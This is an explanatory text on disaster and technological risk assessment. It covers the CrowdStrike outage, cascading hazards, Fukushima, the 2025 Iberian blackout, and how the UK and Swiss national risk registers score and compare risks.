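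The largest demonstration so far came on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent an update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. Falcon looks for signs of attack and runs in the core of the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. The update contained a rule that used 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

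None of CrowdStrike's safeguards stopped the fault. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so neither testing nor months of normal use had exposed the mismatch. An automatic checker approved the update because of an error of its own. The company then sent it to all customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand, which took days in some organisations.

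Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. If 8.5 million computers each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of crashing on a given day, about 8,500 would crash, rarely more than 300 above or below that. Any model that assumes independent failures would give a negligible chance of all 8.5 million crashing on the same day.

The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered between $0.54 billion and $1.08 billion (cited in Allianz Commercial, 2026). Parametrix published the estimate five days after the outage, so the figure was based more on a model than on company accounts. It excludes smaller firms, most organisations outside the United States, and harm to patients whose hospital treatment was postponed. Delta, one of the worst-affected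 airlines, cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at $500 million.

RUSI, a British defence and security institute, points out that machines running Linux, a different operating system, kept working. It recommends that organisations report which digital services they depend on and avoid relying on too few technologies. Using more technologies makes it less likely that everything will fail at once, but small failures become more frequent. Staff must also maintain and secure more systems, and each additional system may have faults of its own.

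### Attackers and outdated frequencies

The event tree for the ammonia tank treats the wind as random, but an attacker can wait until it blows towards the houses, disable the siren and then open the valve. The probabilities that an engineer would multiply for an accident can therefore all be close to 1 in a planned attack. Stronger protection at one site may also lead the attacker to choose another, so the benefit of a safeguard depends on how the attacker responds.

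Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Any tool that lets attackers make more attempts therefore raises the risk, even if the defences and the attackers' aims stay the same.

This is one reason why past frequencies go out of date so quickly. Industry can use decades of data on hoses and valves because their designs change slowly, but ten years of data on cyber attacks cover software that organisations have since replaced and methods that attackers have abandoned. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, because AI can find and exploit long-standing weaknesses. If so, old systems that have never suffered a serious attack may have become much less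 safe even though they have not changed.

NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) advises organisations to get ready for a wave of software updates to correct decades of neglected faults. Installing updates quickly shortens the time in which attackers can use a known weakness, but leaves less time to find errors in the updates. A faulty, quickly released update to security software caused the CrowdStrike outage. Releasing each update to a small group first reduces this danger, but leaves everyone else exposed to attack for a little longer. Assessing how fast to install updates therefore requires considering both attacks and accidents.

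### The UK's digital resilience scenario

In July 2026 the UK government added "digital resilience failure" to its National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) lists it among seven new risks and says it builds on lessons from the CrowdStrike outage. The government covers deliberate attacks in separate scenarios. The new entry partly addresses a gap in UNDRR's hazard list, which has no clear place for a faulty update among its cyber hazards.

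The scenario is much worse than what happened in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, and widespread failure of smartphones and other smart devices. In 2024, phones kept working and most computers were unaffected.

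The UK government's risk matrix gives the scenario a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years and a "significant" impact, one level below catastrophic. Spread evenly over the period, that likelihood is about 1 to 6 per cent a year. Infosecurity Magazine reports a much wider uncertainty range, from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. Such a wide range is reasonable because the only recent event of a similar type was far smaller. But the rating is too uncertain to show whether digital failure deserves more money than, for example, flooding.

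Organisations can prepare for a failure without knowing precisely how often it will happen. A hospital can assume that one widely used product stops working for a week, then find out which wards lose patient records, how long paper forms would last and whether the backup system uses the same software. Dependencies that belong to other companies are harder to trace. *When digital systems fail* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes digital risks that increasingly cross sectors, institutions and borders, so a hospital may depend on a supplier's supplier that it has never heard of. The UK has begun to deal with this for banks through rules on "critical third parties", technology providers whose failure could threaten the financial system. RUSI suggests extending the idea to the wider economy, although this would be difficult because companies host and run many of the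 services abroad.

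## How one hazard triggers or worsens another

A hospital that loses electricity may also lose phone service and access to patient records, and run out of generator fuel some hours later. The main danger is that all these failures happen on the same day. Analysts who treat linked hazards as independent can underestimate the chance of a combined disaster by a factor of a thousand.

### Triggering, amplifying and compound relationships

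One hazard triggers another when it is the direct cause. For example, an earthquake that cracks an ammonia tank triggers a toxic release. The release is a Natech accident because a natural hazard caused a technological one. A series of hazards in which each triggers the next is called a cascade.

In an amplifying relationship, the first hazard makes the second more likely or more harmful but does not cause it by itself. Influenza damages the lining of the airways, which makes it easier for bacteria to infect the lungs. Many people carry these bacteria without harm, but more of them die of bacterial pneumonia during an influenza epidemic.

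A compound event occurs when hazards strike together or in close succession and their effects combine, even if neither hazard influenced the other. Cyclone Amphan reached India and Bangladesh on 20 May 2020, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic had no effect on the storm, but it made sheltering from the storm riskier, because a respiratory virus spreads in crowded buildings. To reduce crowding, Bangladesh opened some 10,500 shelters in addition to its usual 4,200 or so. It evacuated about 2.4 million people, so each shelter held an average of about 160 people instead of about 570.

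A single disaster can involve all three relationships. *Multi-hazard risk assessment and management* (Tiggeloven, Raymond et al., 2026) describes a series of snowstorms in the mountains of southern California in March 2023. Crews had not cleared the snow from one storm when the next arrived, and two to three metres built up on the roads. Tens of thousands of people could not leave home for up to two weeks. Gas leaks in houses under the snowdrifts started fires, and the blocked roads would have made them harder to fight.

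The type of relationship between two hazards affects what planners can do. They can stop one hazard from triggering another, for example by bolting down a tank, or limit how much one worsens another, for example by vaccinating people against pneumonia. When two unrelated hazards coincide, there is no link to prevent or weaken, so planners need spare capacity instead.

### Interaction matrices

The simplest model is a grid with the same hazards down the side and across the top. Each cell shows whether the row's hazard can trigger or amplify the column's. *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* (Gill and Malamud, 2014) reviews the literature on 21 natural hazards and identifies 90 interactions, which fill about a fifth of the 441 cells. It also sorts the interactions into three levels by how well researchers can characterise them.

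The same format works for other hazards, as in this small example.

| First hazard | Chemical release | Power failure | Disease outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Triggers: tanks and pipes crack | Triggers: lines and substations break | Amplifies: survivors crowd into shelters |
| Flood | Triggers: tanks float off their bases | Triggers: water enters substations | Triggers: sewage reaches drinking water |
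| Power failure | Triggers: cooling systems stop | – | Amplifies: water treatment stops |
| Epidemic | Amplifies: too few staff for maintenance | Amplifies: too few repair crews | – |

A matrix takes little effort to make and helps specialists notice links outside their own field. A reader can also trace a chain through it, for example from earthquake to power failure to disease. But the cells do not show how likely each link is, and a link that matters in one country may be irrelevant in another. Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks*, therefore start from the hazards relevant to one region and how they could interact there.

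People can also set off natural hazards. A second matrix, in *Hazard Interrelationship Matrix (Anthropogenic Processes)* (Gill and Malamud, 2017), covers 18 kinds of human activity that trigger or influence natural hazards, and it includes the same number of natural hazards as the first matrix. It includes only intentional, non-malicious activities, so it would cover pumping out groundwater until the land sinks but not a chemical explosion or a cyber attack.

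The diagrams in the 2025 Hazard Information Profiles are a simpler version of a matrix and show only triggering links, probably for practical reasons. Any two of the 281 hazards could coincide, so a diagram of possible coincidences would have to link all 39,340 pairs. Amplification is a matter of degree and varies by place. Experts can agree that an earthquake can break a dam anywhere in the world, but how much a drought worsens an epidemic depends on local wells and clinics.

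### Calculating a joint probability

To put a number on a link, analysts use conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose the town with the ammonia tank has a 1 in 100 chance of a strong earthquake each year. The other probabilities, also invented, are:

| Event | Chance in a year without an earthquake | Chance if an earthquake strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia release | 1% | 20% |
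| Day-long power failure | 2% | 60% |

The overall yearly probability of each event combines the two columns:

- ammonia release: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0119;
- power failure: 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0258.

These totals don't show whether the two events are independent. If they were, multiplying the totals would give a 0.00031 probability of both in the same year. Emergency crews care more about both happening on the same day. Two independent events in one year have a 1 in 365 chance of falling on the same day, which lowers the estimate to 0.00000084, or once in about 1.2 million years.

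The correct calculation follows the earthquake branch of an event tree. The chance of an earthquake that causes both a release and a power failure is 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.0012 a year, or once in 833 years. Chance coincidences in other years add almost nothing. Assuming independence makes the combined emergency look about 1,400 times rarer than it is. The size of this error depends heavily on the time period chosen, and it is less than fivefold if the two events can fall on any dates in the same year.

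Even the correct figure is probably too low. It is calculated as if the release and the power failure were independent once an earthquake has struck, but a stronger earthquake makes both more likely. Suppose half of the earthquakes are severe, with a 35 per cent chance of a release and a 90 per cent chance of a power failure, and the other half are moderate, with chances of 5 and 30 per cent. The average chances are still 20 and 60 per cent, but the combined emergency would occur about once in 600 years.

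### Bayesian networks

An event tree doubles in size with every yes-or-no event. A Bayesian network is more compact because it records only direct influences. Analysts draw each event as a point, with arrows from causes to effects, and estimate the probability of each event given its direct causes. In the example, let Q be the earthquake, L the leak, B the power failure and S the siren working. The siren depends on the power supply, so:

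P(Q, L, B, S) = P(Q) × P(L | Q) × P(B | Q) × P(S | B)

A complete table for four yes-or-no events needs 15 probabilities, but this network needs only seven. With 20 events, the table would need more than a million, but a network would need at most 80 if no event had more than two direct causes.

The arrow from power to siren is an amplifying link. Suppose the siren works 80 per cent of the time with mains power and 20 per cent of the time without it. After an earthquake, when the chance of losing power is 60 per cent, the chance that the siren fails is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. In the earlier event tree for the tank, gas that drifts towards the houses kills five people if the siren works and 60 if it fails. The expected toll rises from 16 to about 36 for the same amount of gas.

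Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards. If staff in a distant control room learn only that the town has lost power, there is a 23 per cent chance that an earthquake was the cause (0.006 ÷ 0.0258). The chance that the tank is leaking is then nearly 5 per cent, compared with about 1 in 31,000 on an ordinary day. If staff then learn that there was no earthquake, the power cut is no longer a reason to suspect a leak, because nothing else in this network connects the tank to the power supply.

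A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops. This is a serious limitation for infrastructure, because phone networks need electricity and power engineers need phones to restore it. Analysts can represent these loops by repeating the network for each hour, but they then need many more probabilities, which often come from expert judgement. Tiggeloven and colleagues note that Bayesian networks can also include local people's preferences and perceptions of risk. This helps where data are scarce, but it makes the results depend on whom the analysts ask.

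### Extremes that occur together

Some hazards depend on quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or wind speed. In northern Europe a severe cold spell raises demand for electricity, and the air is sometimes still at the same time, which stops wind turbines. To estimate how often very high demand coincides with very little wind, statisticians often use a copula, a function C that joins the separate distributions of two variables, F(x) and G(y), into a joint one:

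H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

A copula lets analysts study each variable separately and then choose how strongly the two are linked. The choice matters most for rare events. The table below assumes a correlation of 0.5 and uses the normal copula, which is based on the bell curve.

| Each extreme occurs | Both in one winter, if independent | Both in one winter, normal copula |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 winters | Once in 10,000 | Once in about 775 |
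| Once in 1,000 winters | Once in 1 million | Once in about 18,000 |

With the normal copula, the link weakens as the extremes become rarer. If one 100-winter extreme occurs, the chance of the other is 13 per cent, but for 1,000-winter extremes it is only about 5 per cent. Another common choice, the t copula with four degrees of freedom, keeps this chance above 25 per cent at the same correlation, however rare the extremes. Two 1,000-winter extremes would then coincide, on average, at least once in 4,000 winters. Fifty years of weather records are too short to establish which copula is right for events this rare, so a careful analyst reports both results.

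### Fukushima as a Natech accident

The best-known Natech accident began on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. According to a 2015 report on the accident by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the earthquake damaged the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's three operating reactors shut down and its emergency generators started, as designed. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant still needed electricity for cooling.

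Large tsunami waves began to arrive about 46 minutes after the earthquake. The plant's defences could withstand waves of up to 5.7 metres, but the ones that arrived were over 14 metres high. The flood disabled almost all the remaining power supplies, including the batteries for many of the instruments. Operators could no longer cool the three reactors or see clearly what was happening inside them. The fuel melted, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped into the air and sea.

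The IAEA found no sign that shaking from the earthquake had damaged the main safety features of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese engineers had allowed large margins for earthquakes but much smaller ones for floods. The plant had several levels of protection, but the tsunami overcame the first three together, a common-cause failure on a very large scale.

Assessors had some warning. Magnitude 9 earthquakes had struck similar geological settings elsewhere in recent decades, although Japanese scientists did not consider one credible off Fukushima. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had used an earthquake model published in 2002 to make a trial estimate of flood levels, and the results were similar to the levels reached in 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the estimate when the tsunami came and had not added any protection in response. The plant's probabilistic safety assessments also left out internal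 flooding.

The earthquake and tsunami also made the nuclear accident harder to manage. Rubble, aftershocks and new tsunami alerts delayed work at the plant. Japan had separate arrangements for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, and no coordinated plan for both at once. Earthquake damage made it difficult to open the emergency centre five kilometres from the plant, and rising radiation forced staff to leave it within days.

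### The health toll of the evacuation

The government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant and told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. More than 150,000 residents eventually moved, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, from causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure. They had not received excessive doses of radiation. Staff had hurried them onto buses, and the journey interrupted their medical care.

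Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, give a similar count for three hospitals, where 43 patients died immediately after evacuation and 17 more died within three months. In the city of Minamisoma, over 30 per cent of the deaths that officials linked to the disaster occurred more than six months after the earthquake.

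In Japan, "disaster-related death" is a legal category. Bereaved families must apply, and a local committee decides whether the physical strain of the disaster caused the death. Matsumoto and colleagues think the count may be too low because standards vary between committees and some families never apply. Even so, officials have certified more than 2,300 such deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, where the earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 1,600 people. The total covers everyone displaced in the prefecture, so the nuclear accident did not cause all of these deaths.

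Staying was not necessarily the right choice for everybody. One contributor to the symposium estimated that, in an accident like the one at Fukushima's second reactor, two days indoors followed by five days without protection would cut a person's radiation dose over the week to about 40 per cent of the dose outdoors. For a frail patient, staying might have been safer than a long bus journey. But hospitals in the zone where people were supposed to stay indoors ran short of staff and supplies, and had to evacuate in a hurry. Comparing only radiation doses would not have revealed this problem, because whether patients could stay depended on roads, deliveries and nurses.

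### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade that started without a natural disaster. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnect (355 megawatts) |
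| 12:33:16 | Generators in Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many of them had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. Within five seconds the grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, or 60 per cent of Spain's demand at the time, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025).

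ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected. Many renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants did not control voltage as required. Operators had to connect reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand, and did not have time to connect the remaining ones.

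Earlier that day, operators had calmed oscillations in the grid, but this also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Automatic protection systems later disconnected some customers. This normally helps when there is too little generation, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

### From the grid to phones, fuel and patients

The failures then spread to other services at different speeds. Beck Peccoz (2025), in a presentation to internet network operators, reported that trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments stopped at once. Mobile data lasted about two hours and mobile calls about four. Petrol stations could not pump fuel without electricity, and traffic jams delayed the tankers that should have refilled emergency generators, so some generators ran out of fuel. Hospitals, airports, water supplies and the core of the internet kept working.

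These delays gave organisations a few hours to act, but few had planned how to use that time. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackout in Spain* that no Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a blackout. Staff were often unfamiliar with the older radios that would have been most useful. At least one person died when a home ventilator stopped. In Asturias, emergency calls fell slightly, possibly because people could not get through. The number of calls was therefore a poor measure of how serious the blackout was.

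Authorities confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout, half of them from fires or fumes when people used other sources of light, heat or power. The total was probably much higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected from 15 years of data, adjusting for temperature, holidays and COVID-19. Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of these. Portugal had no clear increase.

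Over the whole week, the estimate for Spain falls to 72 more deaths than expected, with a range from 202 fewer to 319 more. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or the effect may be too small to detect over a full week. The weather was mild during the blackout. In a heatwave, the same blackout would have been a compound event, because the people who most needed air conditioning would have had none.

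### How far the models reach

Analysts can now quantify parts of a technological cascade. In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) modelled how power failures in Europe spread to internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another. In the Iberian blackout, traffic at four major exchanges fell by 33 to 70 per cent, and the disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola. The industry standard requires 12 hours of backup fuel, but the Spanish grid took 16 hours to recover.

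One study used open data to link 552 buildings that host exchanges to their three nearest high-voltage substations, then simulated the loss of the most central 5 per cent of Europe's substations. This directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of exchange sites (counting each exchange in each building separately), but between 9 and 52 per cent lost power once the grid had split into disconnected parts. The range is wide because it is uncertain which parts would keep enough generation to survive. Even at the lower figure, most of the outages come from the failure spreading through the grid, which a study of individual substations would miss.

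Planners can also use the model to choose which substations to protect. If an attacker disabled ten substations, 167 exchange sites would go offline. Protecting the ten substations that the model selects would reduce this to 47, compared with 80 for the best standard way of choosing them. The model counts only exchange sites, so estimating how many ambulance calls would fail or how many patients would die would require further models.

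Few models show how a hazard of one type triggers or worsens a hazard of another type. Tiggeloven and colleagues drew on a June 2024 conference in Amsterdam, with about 280 participants, to assess the state of multi-hazard research. The session on critical infrastructure covered floods, storms and volcanoes but no human-made hazards. Disaster and health researchers have also found it hard to work together, although outbreaks often follow floods. Most projects to evaluate warning systems deal with weather and water, where forecasting is most advanced.

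The researchers grouped the obstacles and their recommendations under four themes, which the table shortens.

| Theme | Main barriers | Recommended priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment tools | Tools that only experts can use; scattered data | Design tools with their users; agree common data standards |
| Complex risks | Poor data on how vulnerability changes over time | Combine several methods; coordinate disaster and climate policy |
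| New technologies | Biased or opaque AI models; high costs | Make models easier to interpret; share open tools and data |
| Governance | Local responsibility without money or authority | Set legal duties for each level of government; fund people who can translate between scientists and officials |

In a survey before the conference, nearly half of respondents named limited data as a major obstacle. Only 86 people replied, mostly academics, and the researchers acknowledge that European views dominate their findings. The recommendations are sensible but broad. They are not costed or ranked, so a government that could fund only one would need other advice to choose it.

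The shortage of data on technological hazards is partly deliberate. Tiggeloven and colleagues note that a detailed map of a power grid helps researchers model cascades but could help an attacker too, and they favour direct cooperation between researchers and operators over publication. However, Shreedhar and colleagues built their map from public sources, and it correctly included the substation that supplied the power for 58 of 61 Dutch buildings. An attacker could do the same, so secrecy protects operators less than they might expect.

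## How governments compare different risks on one scale

Many national risk assessments give each danger one score for likelihood and one for impact. Governments use these common scores because they have to pay for protection against different dangers from the same budget, and specialists' results are not directly comparable. For example, an epidemiologist estimates how many people a virus would infect, a chemical engineer calculates expected deaths per year, and a grid operator simulates the loss of a power station.

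The UK compares different risks on one scale in its National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. The public version is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July. It covers only acute risks and has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The previous edition, from January 2025, had 89 entries. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks and removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The linked scenarios appear to be extra versions of risks already on the list. For example, river, coastal and surface water flooding have separate entries under one number.

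### One risk from start to finish

The failure of water infrastructure is a good risk to follow through the process, because its score changed dramatically in 2026.

Officials first decide whether a risk belongs in the assessment. They consult experts in government, industry and universities, and include a risk if it would do substantial harm at a national level. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they want a representative set of risks rather than a complete list, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share. Losing drinking water qualifies because hospitals, schools and care homes struggle to function without water. The 2026 register also has a new entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure. The government assesses accidents and attacks differently, although the two might look the same to a household that loses its water.

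Each risk has an owner, usually the department that deals with the subject from day to day, which writes the scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact. Defra owns the water risks and knows the industry better than the Cabinet Office does. But a department that scores its own risks may prefer a high score to help it win money, or a low one to avoid awkward questions about its plans.

The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. Every risk needs one because, without a common standard, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and draw on evidence such as intelligence reports, data or past events. For water, according to the UK government's guide to the 2026 register, the usual response of tankers and bottled water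 might not be enough if hundreds of thousands of customers lost their supply, or if an outage lasted for weeks or months. Officials might then consider moving people to places that still had water.

Next, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or the next two years if it is an attack. For accidents and natural hazards, analysts use data, models and expert judgement. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. Water failure falls in the 5 to 25 per cent band.

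The owner also scores the scenario's impact on seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries and evacuation;
- behaviour, including public outrage;
- essential services, such as transport, health care and energy;
- the economy;
- the environment;
- security, including the police, armed forces and courts;
- international relations.

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven scores into an overall score from 1 to 5. Panels of outside and government experts then look for missing evidence, uncertainty and inconsistent scores. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published with the register, adds that each panel now has an independent chair.

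Finally, the UK government places the risk on a matrix with five columns for likelihood and five rows for impact. Water failure is now in the top row, "catastrophic", in the same cell as a pandemic. On the matrix in the government's *National Risk Register* (2025), it was in the bottom row, "minor". The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected. The assessed impact grew by a factor of hundreds in 18 months, far more than the danger itself did. A business that had used the 2025 matrix to decide what to prepare for could reasonably have ignored water failure, and it had no way to know that further analysis could change the score so much.

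### What the likelihood bands mean

Officials rate both likelihood and impact on roughly logarithmic scales, in which each step is a multiple of the one before. For likelihood, each band starts at five times the level of the previous one. These scales let officials fit very rare and fairly common events onto one page.

The different time periods make the bands harder to interpret. If the yearly chance of an event is constant, and the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is P, then the yearly chance y is:

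y = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5 per cent chance over five years converts to an annual chance of 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.0 per cent, while the same chance over two years converts to 1 − 0.95^(1/2), or about 2.5 per cent a year.

| Score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, non-malicious (five years) | Yearly chance, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
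| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

The difference matters for risks that could come from either an accident or an attack. Three entries in the 2026 register involve the loss of satellites or their services, one each for accidental disruption, severe space weather and deliberate disruption. All three have a likelihood score of 4 and a "significant" impact, so they share a cell. But the score implies a yearly chance of 1.0 to 5.6 per cent for the accident and the space weather, and 2.5 to 13.4 per cent for the attack. If officials assessed the attack over five years, the same yearly rate would give a range of 12 to 51 per cent, much of which falls in the highest band.

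The government assesses malicious threats over two years because they can change much more quickly than accidents or the weather. This is sensible, since a forecast of a hostile state's aims in five years would be little better than a guess. Officials could keep the two-year assessment and still publish a yearly rate beside it, so that readers could compare malicious threats with other risks.

Readers who see only the verbal labels could also get opposite impressions of the same probability. The 2026 guide calls a 5 to 25 per cent chance of a pandemic "High". The 2025 register reproduces the standard vocabulary of UK intelligence analysts, in which the same range is "highly unlikely". Both labels are defensible, because a 10 per cent chance is high for a national catastrophe but low for an everyday event.

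### How the impact score compares different harms

The 2025 register gives examples of the thresholds for deaths and economic cost. Together they imply a price for a life, though nobody has written one down. The last column below shows the lowest cost in each band divided by the lowest number of deaths, assuming that "tens of millions" begins at £10 million, and so on.

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied cost per death |
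|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | £1.0 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions | £5.0 million |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10.0 million |

If two events with the same score are equally serious, the implied value of a life is ten times higher at the top of the scale than at the bottom. This is because the cost bands grow by a factor of ten at each step, while the death bands grow by a factor of five. The difference may be justified, because very large economic losses can harm people in ways that the death toll omits. It could equally be a side effect of choosing round numbers.

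How officials combine the seven dimensions matters even more. Suppose a water failure scored 5 for essential services, 4 for the economy, 3 each for human welfare and behaviour, 2 each for the environment and security, and 0 for international relations. The average is 2.7, which rounds to 3, or "moderate", but the highest score is 5, or "catastrophic". The 2025 register states only that the scores "are then combined", while the 2026 guide describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences". Neither gives the formula. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, averages its impact measures, so a 4 there may not mean the same as a 4 in the national register.

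The scoring focuses mainly on harm within the UK, even when the event happens elsewhere, so deaths abroad count for little. This is reasonable for a document that helps British emergency services plan, but the scores are a poor measure of how bad an event would be for the world.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Tony Cox, is the best-known mathematical case against this format. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The wide bands give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes give the smaller of two risks the higher one. Severity ratings also depend on judgements that the finished matrix does not show, including how much the rater dislikes uncertainty. Where rare events are also the most severe, decisions based on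 a matrix can be worse than random ones.

The UK matrix has all of these problems to some degree. A score of 4 for both likelihood and deaths covers risks from a 5 per cent chance of 201 deaths to a 25 per cent chance of 1,000. Multiplying chance by deaths gives an expected toll of about 10 in the first case and 250 in the second, yet both fall in the same cell. Seven entries currently share the cell for a likelihood of 4 and a significant impact. They include heavy snow, a failure of digital systems and an outbreak of a new infectious disease, and the matrix cannot show which is worst.

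It can also reverse the order of two risks. In this invented example, officials rate the second risk as more likely and give both the same impact score:

| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 900 | 3, 4 | 36 |
| B | 6% | 250 | 4, 4 | 15 |

Risk A would kill more than twice as many people on average, but B looks worse on the matrix.

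The logarithmic scales limit this kind of error. Because the bands for likelihood and deaths both grow fivefold, a step up in one roughly cancels a step down in the other. If one risk's two scores add up to at least two more than another's, it has more expected deaths, provided that both risks cover the same period and neither is in the highest or lowest band on either scale. Users can therefore trust large differences in total score more than small ones in the middle of the matrix.

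This reassurance does not extend to the top row, which has no upper limit. An event that kills 1,001 people and one that kills 840,000, the toll in the pandemic scenario, can both score 5. A disaster with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000, while one with a 20 per cent chance of killing 2,000 has an expected toll of 400. Yet the matrix puts the second disaster three columns closer to the high-risk corner. Officials could largely solve this by continuing the matrix's fivefold pattern, adding rows for 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 deaths and so on.

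Secrecy also distorts the comparison, because the government groups some sensitive risks, such as attacks on infrastructure, and plots their average scores. If one attack scored 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and another scored 2 and 4, the group would appear at 3 for both, which matches neither attack.

In the register's defence, Cox was mainly criticising matrices that turn each cell into a priority, often coloured red, amber or green. The UK matrix is a summary, and pages on individual risks show uncertainty as lines around each point and list the capabilities a response would need. The seven impact dimensions also include harms that a calculation of expected deaths would miss. But the 2026 guide lists the "most significant risks" on the basis of likelihood and impact, and busy readers are likely to remember that list. The matrix is useful for checking whether a plan has overlooked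 a serious danger, but much less useful for deciding how to divide money between two dangers in neighbouring cells.

### Swiss francs and Dutch criteria

Switzerland avoids some of these problems by using continuous numbers. In the 2020 edition of its national risk analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection assessed 44 hazards, from earthquakes to electricity shortages. Experts described each hazard at three intensities (significant, major and extreme) and analysed the major one in detail. They estimated once in how many years it would occur and measured the damage with 12 indicators covering people, the environment, the economy and society. They then converted the damage on every indicator into Swiss francs and added up the amounts.

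Officials can multiply a risk's frequency directly by its damage to get the average loss per year. In an invented example, a power shortage that happens once in 50 years and does 20 billion francs of damage causes an average loss of 400 million francs a year. An earthquake that happens once in 1,000 years and does 100 billion francs of damage causes an average loss of 100 million. Officials can compare these amounts with the cost of prevention, but they can't compare a score of 4 with it.

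To add up the damage, the Swiss have to put a price on a death, a ruined habitat and lost public confidence. Many people find this distasteful, and some of the prices are little more than conventions. But critics can see the prices and test whether changing them alters the ranking. The British table relies on the same kind of judgement, but readers have to work out the implied prices themselves.

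The Swiss also treat attacks differently. They rate how plausible a deliberate event is, without giving it a frequency, and plot such events on a separate diagram. This gives up the single ranking that the UK matrix offers, but it may be more honest if analysts have no good basis for saying that a terrorist attack is twice as likely as a flood.

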